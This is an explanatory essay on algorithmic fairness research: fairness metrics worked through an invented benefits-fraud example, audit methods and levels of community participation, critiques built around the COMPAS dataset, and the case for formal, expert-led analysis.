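# Fairness research and the priorities of affected communities: the dispute over abstraction and the use of co-designed audits

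## Fairness metrics, algorithm audits and levels of participation

Algorithmic fairness research examines whether automated systems treat groups or individuals unjustly, and how to measure and reduce this. These systems score or sort people, for example by estimating whether a borrower will repay a loan or whether a benefit claim is fraudulent. *The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) opens with a typical finding, about a health tool that scores roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. The tool used the expected cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how sick the patient was. Black patients cost less because they faced more barriers to care, so the tool rated them healthier than they were. Of the patients it picked for extra care, 17.7% were Black. The researchers who uncovered the problem calculated that a corrected tool would have raised that share to 46.5%.

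Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, note a complaint among scholars that fairness research can lose touch with the priorities of affected communities and turn the lived experience of discrimination into an intellectual exercise. In this dispute, an affected community is a group of people who share a situation, identity or place and are subject to a system's decisions or outputs, whether or not they use the system. Lived experience is knowledge of a harm gained by undergoing it. Judging the complaint requires some knowledge of the formulas used to measure fairness.

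### Three fairness metrics

A fairness metric is a formula that compares a system's outcomes or errors between groups. For example, a model might flag benefit claimants for possible fraud. Let Ŷ be 1 if the model flags a person and 0 otherwise, Y be 1 if the person is actually ineligible and 0 otherwise, and G be the person's group. P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) is then the share of group a that the model flags.

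Equal selection rates, also known as demographic or statistical parity, means that the model flags the same share of each group, whatever the truth about them:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = b)

Equal error rates, or equalised odds, means that ineligible people face the same chance of a flag in both groups, and that eligible people do too:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = b), for y = 0 and for y = 1

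Equal precision, or predictive parity, means that a flag is right equally often in both groups:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = b)

Comparing selection rates doesn't require knowing who was truly ineligible. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) gives this as the reason many legal and professional frameworks have adopted that test. Equal error rates and equal precision both depend on a reliable record of who was truly ineligible. The argument for equal precision is that a flag should mean the same thing whoever receives it, and *FairBED* (2026) describes equal precision as a growing priority in healthcare.

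An invented example shows how the three come apart. A benefits office runs its fraud model on two districts of 1,000 claimants each.

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Ineligible claimants | 100 | 300 |
| Ineligible and flagged | 80 | 240 |
| Eligible claimants | 900 | 700 |
| Eligible and flagged | 90 | 70 |
| Selection rate | 170 of 1,000 = 17% | 310 of 1,000 = 31% |
| Catch rate (ineligible people flagged) | 80% | 80% |
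| False-flag rate (eligible people flagged) | 10% | 10% |
| Precision | 80 of 170 = 47% | 240 of 310 = 77% |

The model is fair when judged by error rates. An honest claimant has a one-in-ten chance of being flagged in either district. But more than half of the claimants flagged in district A are honest, compared with fewer than a quarter in district B. Selection rates also differ between the districts.

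The cause is the base rate, meaning the share of each district that is ineligible: 10% in A and 30% in B. A selection rate is a blend of the catch rate and the false-flag rate, weighted by the base rate:

selection rate = catch rate × base rate + false-flag rate × (1 − base rate)

If both districts have the same catch rate and the same false-flag rate, the gap between their selection rates equals the gap in base rates times the difference between the catch rate and the false-flag rate. In this example, the gap is 0.20 × 0.70, or 14 percentage points. It disappears only if the base rates match or if the model flags eligible and ineligible people at the same rate, which is no better than choosing people at random. Bargh and colleagues reach the same result in general form. Precision also depends on the base rate. District A has nine eligible people for every ineligible one, so even a 10% false-flag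 rate produces more wrong flags than right ones.

Equalizing one metric across the two groups makes another worse. To match A's precision to B's while still catching 80 of A's 100 ineligible claimants, the office would have to cut the wrong flags in A from 90 to about 23. An honest person in B would then be nearly four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as an honest person in A. If the office instead equalized selection rates by flagging 310 people in A, at least 210 of those flags would be wrong, because only 100 people there are ineligible. Researchers first explored these conflicts during a public argument over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending.

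The result of a single metric can depend on which outcome is counted. Carey and Wu describe a looser version of the selection test that takes the ratio of the two groups' rates and accepts anything above 0.8, in line with the "four-fifths rule" in American discrimination law. In the example, the model flags 17% of people in A and 31% in B, a ratio of 0.55, which fails the test. If the test instead counts the people the model leaves alone, 83% in A and 69% in B, the ratio is 0.83, which passes. Carey and Wu also point out that the office could satisfy the requirement of equal selection rates while choosing carefully in one district and at random in the other.

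### What the three metrics leave out

Suppose a flag stops a claimant's payments until someone checks the file, and the check takes two weeks in A and twenty in B. The 90 honest claimants flagged in A would lose a total of 180 weeks of payments, while the 70 in B would lose 1,400. The percentages in the table would not change. They also would not change if claimants in B had no way to appeal, or if a suspension there usually ended in eviction.

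The office could easily fix some of this by logging the weeks without payment and comparing the districts, which would be a good fairness metric, though not one of the standard three. Other gaps are harder to fix. People who heard about the suspensions and stopped applying are missing from the 1,000. The office also knows who was ineligible only from earlier investigations, so if investigators used to search harder in B, part of that 30% base rate reflects the extra searching. Finally, the metrics are averages. Carey and Wu stress that they protect the "average" member of a group but guarantee nothing to an individual or to a smaller group within it.

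*Testing discrimination in practice*, a chapter in a textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, warns against treating a passed fairness test as proof that a system is fair, partly because real decisions are usually a long series of small ones. An audit is the way to find out what happens along that series.

### Who carries out an algorithm audit

An algorithm audit is a systematic investigation of what an automated system does and whom it harms, though Vecchione and colleagues find that people apply the term to almost any empirical study of an algorithm. An auditor's access depends largely on whether the auditor is the company itself, a firm it has hired, or an outsider.

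A company that audits its own system can in principle inspect everything, including the code, training data and past decisions. It still lacks some information. The benefits office, for example, never learns the truth about claimants it did not investigate. The public also has to trust the company's account of the result.

Companies that commission audits can limit what the auditors examine. HireVue, which sells software for screening job candidates, commissioned an audit that found no bias. But *Making Algorithms Public* (Geiger, Tandon and colleagues, 2024) reports that HireVue excluded its most disputed features, including facial analysis, from the audit, and Vecchione and colleagues add that the auditors published no details of the data they had used. Another screening company, Pymetrics, gave outside researchers access and then co-authored the resulting paper with them. The paper found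 no bias above the legal threshold, but it did not examine combinations such as race and gender together.

Outsiders without permission to inspect a system have to work from what they can observe from outside. In the Gender Shades project, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran photographs through three commercial systems that label faces as male or female and compared the results with the correct labels. All three systems were less accurate on faces that were both darker and more feminine. Other outsiders write programs that pose as users, or ask real users to share their data. In Europe, people can also use a subject access request to legally demand a copy of the data an organisation holds about them, then give that copy to researchers.

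One advantage of an external audit is that the auditor can test a product as customers are likely to use it. When the American Civil Liberties Union ran members of Congress through Amazon's face recognition service, it wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots. The testers had used the default confidence threshold of 80%, and Amazon objected that they should have set it at 99%. Some systems, though, are nearly closed to outsiders. The company behind ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunshots in cities, resisted a full audit, and Geiger and colleagues judge that an external one would be dangerous and infeasible.

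### The civil-rights origin of audit studies

Algorithm auditors borrowed much of their method from the audit study, an older kind of field experiment. Gaddis (2018), in *Audit Studies*, defines it as an experiment in which a researcher randomly varies one or more characteristics of real or hypothetical people and sends them out to measure the effect, for instance on a job application. Accounts of its origin differ. *Testing discrimination in practice* credits the US housing department in the 1970s. Vecchione and colleagues start in the 1940s and 1950s, when civic groups and researchers worked together to document racial discrimination that was still legal, and an audit from 1950 supports the earlier date.

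That year the Committee on Civil Rights in East Manhattan, an interracial group of volunteers, sent 153 of its members to 62 restaurants. Black teams and white teams dined at the same places and filled in a survey straight afterwards. No restaurant refused the Black testers, but HuffPost's *The Jim Crow North?* (2014) reports that staff seated some of them beside kitchens and bathrooms, hurried or ignored them, and sometimes charged them more than white diners for the same dishes. One tester, Olivia Pleasants Frost, said she was seated behind a partition used to stack supplies, while the white team chose its own table in a half-empty room. None of the white testers reported discrimination.

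The committee used the results to press restaurant owners and unions for pledges of equal treatment. A second round in 1952 found significantly less discrimination, but New York State had strengthened enforcement shortly before, so the decline cannot be attributed to the audit alone. Schuman, Singer and Donovan repeated the test at 20 restaurants in 1981 and still found substantial discrimination (*Discriminatory behavior in New York restaurants*, 1983).

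Audits grew larger and more controlled after that. In the 1970s the housing department paid for tests across the country, still with local groups and live testers. Later researchers turned to correspondence studies, which replace the tester with a fictitious application. In the best-known example, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with invented résumés, and white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than Black-sounding ones. A few researchers could test over a thousand employers and attribute the gap to the name with some confidence, without needing anyone who had faced discrimination to take part.

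Vecchione and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 hiring audits, only 13 of which followed applicants as far as a job offer. The review found substantial further discrimination after the callback, which audits that end at the callback cannot detect.

### Levels of participation

People can take part in an audit without having power over it. In a study of car dealerships by Ian Ayres and Peter Siegelman, 38 testers bargained at about 150 showrooms, and Black men received final offers around $1,100 higher than white men did. The study could not have been done without the testers, but they followed a script that governed their words, manner and clothes. The Manhattan volunteers, by contrast, belonged to the group that ran the audit.

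Such cases can be sorted by who decides. At the lowest level, the benefits office only informs claimants that it uses a fraud model and that someone is auditing it. At the next level, the office consults claimants but makes the decision itself. At the third, claimants share decisions with technical investigators, and both must agree before the work goes ahead. At the highest, a claimants' organisation has the final say on what to test and what to publish, and the statisticians assist. One project can involve different levels for different decisions. For example, claimants might share in choosing the questions while the office keeps the right to shelve the findings.

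A user audit, in which ordinary users test a system and report problems, usually amounts to consultation, because somebody else has set the task. Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) describes a user audit of Perspective API, which publishers use to score comments for toxicity. Each of 17 people without technical training rated about 20 comments. Software then predicted how that person would rate a much larger collection and showed where Perspective API's scores differed. Participants chose which topics to examine and wrote reports for the developer, which gave them more freedom than a questionnaire would. But the researchers had chosen the system and built the tool, and the developer would decide whether to change anything. User audits also miss people who are subject to a system without using it, such as benefit claimants whose caseworkers use a fraud model.

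A co-designed audit belongs at the level of shared decisions, where affected people and technical investigators decide together on the questions, the methods and the use of the findings. In a community-led audit, affected people or their organisations have the final say and technical investigators assist. The idea predates algorithm audits. Around 1950, American researchers were promoting "community self-surveys" of civil rights, which local people organised and carried out with outside training. In one small, segregated New Jersey town, the advisers suggested random sampling, interviews and, as a further step, matched pairs of testers like those in the Manhattan restaurants. The local committee accepted the sampling and interviews but did not use testers because its members could not agree on them.

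## The charge that fairness research abstracts discrimination away

Unlike the residents of that New Jersey town, the defendants whose records make up the best-known dataset in fairness research had no chance to turn down a research method they disliked. They were arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 or 2014, and then answered a questionnaire for COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. Researchers now use their records as a standard test for new fairness methods.

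Critics of the field often start from this dataset. They accuse researchers of too much abstraction, that is, of leaving out too many details of a situation to model it or reason about it in general. The accusation combines several complaints that each need different evidence.

### From investigation to test bed

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) explains how reporters at the American non-profit newsroom built the data. A public records request brought them the scores of all 18,610 people whom the county had assessed in those two years. They kept the 11,757 whom it had assessed before trial, and matched names and birth dates to court records to find new arrests. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters treated anything above 4 as a prediction of reoffending. For defendants with at least two years of follow-up, they found this:

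| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |
| Share with a new arrest | 51% | 39% |
| Wrongly scored as risky | 45% | 23% |
| Wrongly scored as low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Precision of a medium or high score | 63% | 59% |

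Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been scored as higher risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, answered that the tool was fair because its predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. Both sides' figures were correct. Because the two groups had different rates of new arrests, COMPAS faced the same conflict between error rates and precision as the benefits office.

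By 2019 the COMPAS data had become perhaps the most widely used dataset in the field, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), and it is still in use. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) counts it as one of two "canonical" benchmarks, and *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) includes it among three "well-established" ones. Such papers usually train a new model on the Broward County records to predict who will reoffend, then check how the model's results differ between groups or whether some technique can narrow the gap. They usually don't examine COMPAS itself, and the county's judges never saw the new models.

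The data also has faults. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* showed that ProPublica kept too many reoffenders when it assembled the file, which raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The shares with a new arrest in the table are therefore too high, and precision is also wrong. Correcting the mistake barely changes the error rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. But researchers had been testing methods on the file for three years, apparently without looking closely at how it was assembled.

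*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the field's data, adds that several of the risk factors COMPAS uses are missing from the dataset. It also repeats the 2021 advice of Bao and colleagues that researchers stop demonstrating new methods on COMPAS, because results without context could mislead the debate about criminal justice. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) lists their objections, including the lack of any reliable record of who actually reoffended, but still uses the data so that readers can compare its method with an earlier one tested on the same data. This need for comparison can keep a benchmark in use despite criticism.

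### Five ways to lose the context

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) make the most detailed version of the complaint in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. Most of them were computer scientists or worked closely with the field, and they call abstraction essential to computing and most individual papers excellent on their own terms. They object to where researchers draw the boundary of the system they study. A typical paper covers a model, its inputs and its outputs. They argue that fairness is a property of social settings such as courts and workplaces, where software is only one part. They describe five "traps" that follow from drawing the boundary too narrowly.

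The framing trap is modeling only part of the system that has to be fair. In the benefits office example, the model wrongly flags 10% of honest claimants in both districts. Suppose caseworkers must confirm each flag, and they throw out half of the wrong ones in district A but none in district B. The office then wrongly stops payments to 5% of honest claimants in A and 10% in B, even though the model's error rates are equal. Selbst and colleagues make the same point about judges, who follow risk scores only some of the time. A vendor may promise that certain cut-offs keep the racial gap below some percentage, but that promise is of little use if judges override the score more often for one group.

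The portability trap is the mistake of carrying a solution from one setting to another where its assumptions fail. Computer scientists value code that works anywhere. *FairSplit* (2026), for instance, tests one method on census incomes, the Broward records and photographs of faces, where one task is to recognise high cheekbones. A method might assume that the recorded outcome is close to the truth. That may be reasonable for loan repayments, which a bank can observe, but wrong for crime, which the police observe only in part.

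The formalism trap is the mistake of treating a formula as a complete definition of fairness. Whether a firing is legal may depend on the employer's reason, even though the outcome is the same either way. Similarly, under the four-fifths rule in American law, a ratio below 0.8 is only the first step in the legal argument. The employer can reply that the test is job-related and necessary, and the worker can then reply that the employer refused an equally effective test that discriminates less. A formula for the ratio includes neither reply. Mathematics also cannot settle which metric to use when two conflict, because the more harmful kind of error depends on the setting. In hiring, a false negative ends a good applicant's chances, while a false positive means the employer spends an hour or so interviewing a weak one. In a bail hearing, a false positive is more harmful because a wrongly high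 score can keep somebody in jail.

The ripple effect trap is forgetting that a tool changes the place where people use it. Selbst and colleagues count at least seven purposes of punishment, among them rehabilitation, deterrence and keeping dangerous people off the streets. A risk score is relevant only to the last of these. A judge who gets a score for danger but none for rehabilitation may come to give danger more weight. Defendants can react too. The COMPAS questionnaire included questions such as how many of a person's friends had been arrested, and anyone who understands how the answers will be used has a reason to lie.

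The solutionism trap is assuming that the answer to a problem must involve technology. For example, a county that wants to jail fewer people before trial could release everyone charged with a non-violent offence by default, without scoring anyone's risk.

How much damage the traps do depends on whether the missing details would change the verdict on fairness, and on whether researchers could simply add them to the model. Selbst and colleagues cite field research in which judges did not consistently follow the scores, so the details missing in the framing trap probably would change the verdict. But researchers may be able to add them, since anyone with records of the judges' decisions can compute error rates for the rulings instead of the scores. Selbst and colleagues themselves propose a similar remedy, widening the boundary of the model to include at least one human or institutional part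 of the system. The formalism trap is harder to escape by adding variables, because people continue to disagree about what fairness requires and choosing a formula means choosing one answer.

### Distance from the people harmed

In *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022) focus on how abstraction affects the people who build models, more than on whether the models are accurate. They accept that abstraction is vital in mathematics and that formal definitions can reduce vagueness. But they argue that when researchers discuss fairness as a mathematical or philosophical concept, the consequences of a failure become "a distant statistical or conceptual problem", and the person behind each data point becomes easier to overlook. Fairness is part of daily life for the people whom the systems fail, but Birhane and colleagues suspect that privileged researchers find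 the abstraction convenient, since the systems rarely fail them.

The COMPAS case illustrates the charge. ProPublica's original story was about named people. It reported that COMPAS had rated Brisha Borden a high risk and Vernon Prater a low one, but that Borden had since faced no new charges, while Prater was serving eight years for breaking into a warehouse and stealing electronics. Ten years later, *FairRF* (2026) describes the same file as the criminal histories of "offenders" and has its model predict who will "recidivate". The county had scored these people before trial, so many of them had not yet been convicted of the charge they were arrested on.

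Birhane and colleagues looked at how papers from two leading AI ethics conferences had used ProPublica's work. Many mentioned it briefly, then turned to making predictions of reoffending fairer. These papers did not address why the police and courts regard some people as more likely to offend, how the data were produced, whether a better prediction tool might do marginalised groups more harm than good, or how to help people after their release. One example is a paper by Taskesen and colleagues that proposes a statistical test of fairness and demonstrates it on the COMPAS data. Taskesen and colleagues warn that a "vicious" inspector could misuse the test. Birhane and colleagues reply that this warning misses the larger problem, because an ordinary inspector doing their job in an unjust system can cause plenty of harm.

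They also found exceptions. Fogliato and colleagues studied racial bias in the arrest records that such tools rely on, including how police respond to crime in segregated areas. Krafft and colleagues designed an auditing toolkit with community organisers and people who had experienced marginalisation.

A close reading like this can establish what the papers leave out, but it is weaker evidence about why. According to the distance argument, working with numbers causes researchers to pay less attention to harm. Short page limits would produce the same omissions, as would reviewers who reward new methods or a division of labour in which others study the courts. Separating these explanations would require following researchers over time or comparing those who work from the table with those who work from the case files, and Birhane and colleagues did neither. It also seems relevant that ProPublica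 needed the table, because Borden's story alone could not have shown whether the error in her case was rare.

### Parachute research

Scientists in other fields use the term "parachute research" for outsiders taking data or stories from a community and leaving without benefiting it. Timnit Gebru, one of the two researchers behind Gender Shades, warns in *Race and Gender* (2019) that research on AI fairness is heading the same way. She argues that a field adds to communities' marginalisation when it builds careers on their pain, borrows their language for describing it, and gives those careers to people from more powerful groups. She thinks this also makes for bad science, because the outsiders don't understand what they are studying.

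Gebru's evidence is mostly about who was included in AI institutions and events around 2018 and 2019. Stanford University launched an institute for human-centred AI whose website at first listed 121 professors, none of them Black. At least seven of the nine organisers of a workshop on AI ethics at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, were white. Her sharpest example is Amazon, whose leaders published a series of blog posts attacking a study in which two Black women, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, had found bias in the company's face analysis software. Shortly afterwards, Amazon announced that it would fund fairness research jointly with the US National Science Foundation. Gebru calls this "capture and neutralize".

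Gebru is a party to the dispute because she helped to write the open letter defending that study. She therefore has first-hand knowledge, but her involvement is also a reason to look for other evidence. A list of organisers shows who got the positions, but not whether they consulted anybody or what the people they wrote about received. Proving the charge against the field as a whole would require tracing both who gained from a body of research and what the community received.

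The COMPAS dataset fits the description in part. Nobody asked the Broward defendants whether their arrests could serve as a benchmark, though the records were public and ProPublica had collected them to hold a powerful institution to account. ProPublica's use could plausibly have helped people in the defendants' position. It is much harder to see what they gain when a new method scores two points better on their records, unless a court adopts it. Researchers could write those papers by downloading the file without ever visiting Broward County, which is perhaps worse than parachuting in.

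### Race as a fixed attribute

All three standard metrics need a variable for the group, and the Broward file takes its race variable from the sheriff's office, which sorted people into Black, white, Hispanic, Asian, Native American and other. For *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020) asked Jeff Larson, one of the ProPublica reporters, how the office assigned these categories, and he did not know. Police forces may ask the person, copy an existing state record or let an officer judge by eye. A sociologist who studied imprisonment in Wisconsin told Hanna and colleagues that a person's recorded race can differ between records even within one jurisdiction.

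Their wider argument is that fairness researchers treat race as a fixed attribute of a person, like height, when it is really a product of history and institutions. American census-takers, for example, used to record people's race as they saw it. From 1960 the census asked people to identify themselves, which changed what the answer measured. Hanna and colleagues borrow from sociology a list of distinct things that "race" can refer to:

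- the identity a person would give in their own words;
- the box they tick on a form;
- the race that others see, either at a glance or after hearing an accent or a surname;
- the race they believe others see;
- physical features such as skin colour.

The right measure of race depends on the question. If the worry is that police stop people because of how they look, what the officer saw matters more than how the person identifies. If the question is how people vote, how they identify is the better measure. For a similar reason, Gender Shades grouped faces by skin type, rejecting racial labels as too unstable.

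A second part of the argument concerns the formulas. The condition for equal error rates stays the same if groups a and b are swapped, so a gap of 20 points against Black defendants counts as much as a gap of 20 points against white ones. Hanna and colleagues object that this makes groups interchangeable and hides the fact that one has historically ranked above the other. Recent uses of the COMPAS data take the interchangeability further. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* uses the data for two separate tasks, one for sex and one for race, and the *FairSplit* experiments define groups by gender and age. Reporters assembled the data to find out whether a tool was biased against Black people, but researchers now also use it in experiments where race is not the attribute being tested.

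Hanna and colleagues still want racial data, because without it nobody could detect a disparity. They reject a proposal by Sebastian Benthall and Bruce Haynes to replace racial categories with "race-like" ones that software would infer from patterns of segregation, because they argue that race still has power whatever one calls it. They ask only that researchers explain where their categories came from, say why they suit the question, and collect more than one measure of race where possible.

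The argument matters in practice only if the choice of measure changes results, as it does in survey research. Hanna and colleagues cite a comparison of five ways of recording race, each of which gave a different picture of inequality in the United States. They also cite work suggesting that people may describe their own race differently after unemployment or prison, which means that in studies using criminal records, the group variable may partly depend on the outcome. It is unknown whether these problems affect ProPublica's figures of 45% and 23%, because the reporters had only the sheriff's label. If officers had mislabelled people at random, the mistakes would have made the gap look smaller rather than created it. If the label depended on a person's record or neighbourhood, the reported gap could be too large or too small.

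### Whether the tool should exist

Ben Green and Lily Hu would object to COMPAS even if it were accurate for everyone and the groups were well measured. They argue that even accurate predictions punish Black people for having lived in the conditions that lead to crime. *Rethinking Fairness* (Weinberg, 2022) includes their argument in a survey of 58 critiques of fairness research. A recurring theme is that researchers ask whether a tool is fair only after somebody has decided what problem it should solve.

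One such decision is what to predict. Like Northpointe, ProPublica counted a new arrest as reoffending, and the papers that reuse its data keep that definition. But arrests depend on the police as well as on the person arrested. Gebru notes that survey data suggest drug use is spread fairly evenly across Oakland, California, but reports of it to the police are concentrated in mostly Black neighbourhoods. A model trained on those reports could predict such reports very well and still be wrong about who uses drugs.

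Abstraction can also leave out possible options. Weinberg cites Mitchell and colleagues on pretrial tools, whose designers typically assume that a judge can release a defendant, set bail or order detention. A court could also offer more support to people awaiting trial, but a model limited to the first three options will never recommend it. A company's goals can also go unexamined. Overdorf and colleagues imagine Uber adjusting the software that matches drivers with riders until drivers of every race and gender earn similar amounts. Uber would pass this fairness test even if the software held down pay for all drivers.

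Gebru applies the point to the gender-labelling software she audited in Gender Shades. Even a more accurate product can put transgender people at risk, for instance by outing them in public, and Gebru says it is often unclear what the software is good for. She complains that few people in the field ask whether some technologies should exist.

Critics claim that working on a tool's fairness crowds out the argument about whether to have the tool at all. Showing that papers skip that question isn't enough to support the claim, because most papers leave most questions out. The best evidence in Weinberg's survey comes from the history of insurance. When American civil rights and feminist activists attacked insurers for setting prices by risk group, the industry promoted "actuarial fairness" as a complex, technical and apolitical matter. The argument shifted from whether insurers should sort people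 this way to whether their predictions were accurate. Rodrigo Ochigame, who did the historical work, presents the industry's response as a deliberate way to escape regulation.

So crowding out can happen, at least when an industry wants it to. An academic testing a new method on the Broward data doesn't necessarily have the same effect. Weinberg's survey can't show how common the problem is, because she selected only works that present themselves as critiques. And sometimes the decision to use a tool really has already been made. Selbst and colleagues mention Pennsylvania, where the law required a risk tool for sentencing, and accept that researchers might then reasonably build the best one they can.

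Weinberg's survey slightly complicates the capture argument, because its criticism was funded by the joint programme between Amazon and the National Science Foundation that Gebru had cited as a warning. Weinberg points out that the programme's call for proposals took the benefits of AI for granted and sought research that would help the public accept it.

### Grounded and ungrounded abstraction

These critics all use abstractions too, such as "marginalised communities" and "parachute research". De Troya and colleagues (2025) observe that some loss of detail seems unavoidable whenever people from different disciplines try to understand each other. It is therefore more useful to ask which abstractions do damage, and Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa (2026) offer a way to tell in *Abstracted Away*. They call abstraction grounded when researchers deliberately choose what to drop and what to keep,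 with the setting in mind. It is ungrounded when researchers strip out details so important that the result fails at its stated goal, or exposes people to material risks and unequal disadvantage in the setting it is meant for.

The three are graduate students at Cornell and Stanford, and their evidence is their own experience. Over six months they recorded 16 hours of conversation about it. Each then separately picked out themes from the notes, and together they wrote three short accounts in a shared voice.

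The first is about an introductory data science course. For one assignment, students had to predict insurance risk from medical records, starting by deleting the unusual patients as noise. The three recognised themselves among the people they were deleting. The assignment included a discussion question about what this might do to the groups who were removed, but students then continued with the cleaned data. An automatic grader marked the work, so they had nobody to raise objections with. The second account is about the start of graduate school, when the three worried that computer vision research was contributing to surveillance and war. Senior colleagues encouraged them to build ethical versions of the technology, and some warned them against becoming merely "the ethics person".

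The third account describes a reading group with scholars from several disciplines, where they finally felt at ease. People there also abstracted, since each had to leave out some of their own field's background to make a point the others could follow. But they did it deliberately, and anyone could ask for the background that had been left out.

Raman and colleagues also use the term "affect abstraction" for the numbness that Birhane and colleagues suspected, in which researchers distance themselves emotionally from harm so that they can keep working. Their account of the data science course describes this numbness first-hand, which a reading of published papers cannot do. It also hints at a different cause, because they write that heavy projects and tight deadlines made it surprisingly easy to put their concern aside. A student rushing through essays about discrimination might do the same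 without any mathematics involved.

Testimony like this can show that something happens and suggest how. If three capable students felt pressure to treat people like themselves as noise, then the pressure exists somewhere, and other researchers can look for it. The testimony can't show how widespread the pressure is, or that abstraction caused it rather than workload and hierarchy. Readers also have little chance to check the details, because Raman and colleagues left out labs and subfields to protect the people involved, and the professors don't give their side. Raman and colleagues acknowledge most of this and say they are not offering a general theory. Their subject is life inside research communities, and being a graduate student who feels out of place is different from being a defendant with a wrong score, even if the two sometimes have the same cause.

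Their distinction is still useful for the COMPAS data. ProPublica reduced thousands of people to a few columns to learn whether a tool made different mistakes about Black and white defendants. The columns were adequate for that, apart from doubts about how the county recorded race. But they are a poor basis for showing that a new method would make courts fairer, because they contain no reliable record of crime and nothing about what judges did with the scores. A paper whose only goal is to compare two algorithms on a common table falls somewhere in between. It is grounded by the first half of the definition, because its stated goal is so small. Whether it meets the second half depends on how readers use the result, which an author can't fully control by adding a caveat.

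## The case for formal and expert-led fairness research

The defence of formal fairness research starts from the limit on what one person can know. Discrimination is often a pattern across thousands of decisions, so finding it requires counting them. An honest claimant whose payments stop knows that the benefits office is wrong about her, but she can't tell from her own case whether it is wrong more often in her district than elsewhere.

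### Patterns that show only in aggregate

Suppose the office's model wrongly flags 10% of honest claimants in district A and 15% in district B. Someone who knows 20 honest claimants in their own district would expect to hear of two wrong flags in A or three in B, and couldn't infer discrimination from either number. An investigator would need the files of about 700 honest claimants from each district to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual level of statistical significance. Yet if B has 100,000 honest claimants, the gap means 5,000 extra wrong flags.

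Sometimes the people affected can't see a mistake. Carey and Wu cite research which found that women are less likely to see advertisements for highly paid jobs such as chief executive. A woman who never sees such an advertisement can't complain about it because she has little reason to suspect she was passed over. Black patients whom the health-cost tool passed over would have had just as little reason to suspect it.

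This argument shows that somebody has to pool the cases, but not that an outside expert has to do it. The Manhattan volunteers of 1950 compared 62 restaurants themselves, and a claimants' organisation could analyse 1,400 files if the office released them. Experts usually have better access, more money and more statistical training, but an organisation could in principle acquire or borrow these.

### Comparable and independent evidence

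Courts, regulators and companies also need results they can compare with a standard or a competitor's results. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), for example, runs many companies' face recognition products through the same tests. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that the leading products had changed in the September 2026 results but that gaps between demographic groups remained, which individual complaints about different products could not have shown.

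A standard measure can also distort behaviour. In *Roles for Computing in Social Change*, Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2019) point out that American regulators intended the four-fifths rule as a guideline for spotting possible discrimination in hiring. Some practitioners now enforce the ratio strictly and neglect other kinds of bias. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become less useful once people have a reason to optimise it.

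Evidence must also convince people who would prefer a different answer. A company wants its product to pass, and may narrow the audit to make sure it does, as HireVue did. Campaigners against the product want it to fail, and the company will point this out if they run the audit. An auditor with no stake in the result is harder to dismiss. But few auditors have no stake at all, and publishing a method that opponents can repeat may protect an audit's credibility better than the auditor's neutrality.

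### What a proof can rule out

Communities that negotiate over a system need to know which of their demands it can meet together. Here the formal work gives a firm answer, and the reasoning is short. Precision is the share of flags that are right, so the number of wrong flags equals the number of right flags times (1 − precision) ÷ precision. Dividing by the number of eligible people gives:

false-flag rate = catch rate × (ineligible people ÷ eligible people) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

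If two districts have the same catch rate and precision, their false-flag rates must be proportional to their ratios of ineligible to eligible people. That ratio is 1 to 9 in district A and 3 to 7 in district B, which explains the nearly fourfold gap in false-flag rates that appeared when the office equalised precision.

Abebe and colleagues stress that conflicts of this kind also apply to human judgment. If claimants persuaded the office to scrap its model and bring back caseworkers, they would face the same choice between equal precision and equal error rates. The conflict disappears only if predictions are perfect, base rates are equal, or the office does not sort people this way. A proof can therefore support the critics' demand to look beyond the model, because it shows that a better model will not remove the conflict.

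### Four roles for computing

Abebe and colleagues accept the criticism that much technical work treats existing injustices as fixed, and they reject the idea that technology alone can solve injustice. But they argue that computing research can support deeper change in four ways, each with its own risks.

Formal research can diagnose problems. Latanya Sweeney found that advertisements suggesting an arrest record appeared more often in searches for first names associated with Black Americans. A person who searches for her own name might see such an advertisement, but she would need to compare results across many names to connect it to race. Abebe and colleagues suggest treating fairness metrics likewise as diagnostic tools more than as solutions. They add that diagnosing a problem doesn't solve it, since Americans already know the extent of homelessness and mass incarceration but lack the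 will or consensus to address them.

Computing can also formalise a vague goal, which gives people something definite to argue about. Suppose a subsidy would cut family X's risk of eviction from 90% to 80%, or family Y's from 50% to 20%. An agency should help Y if it wants the fewest evictions, but X if it wants to protect the family in most danger. Research on income shocks shows that households can rank in exactly opposite orders under these two goals. Pretrial tools raise a similar issue. Some predict whether a defendant will miss any court date, though the legal question is whether the person will flee or commit violence, and many people miss court because they lack transport or confuse the date. An explicit definition lets critics object to this mismatch, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will consult them.

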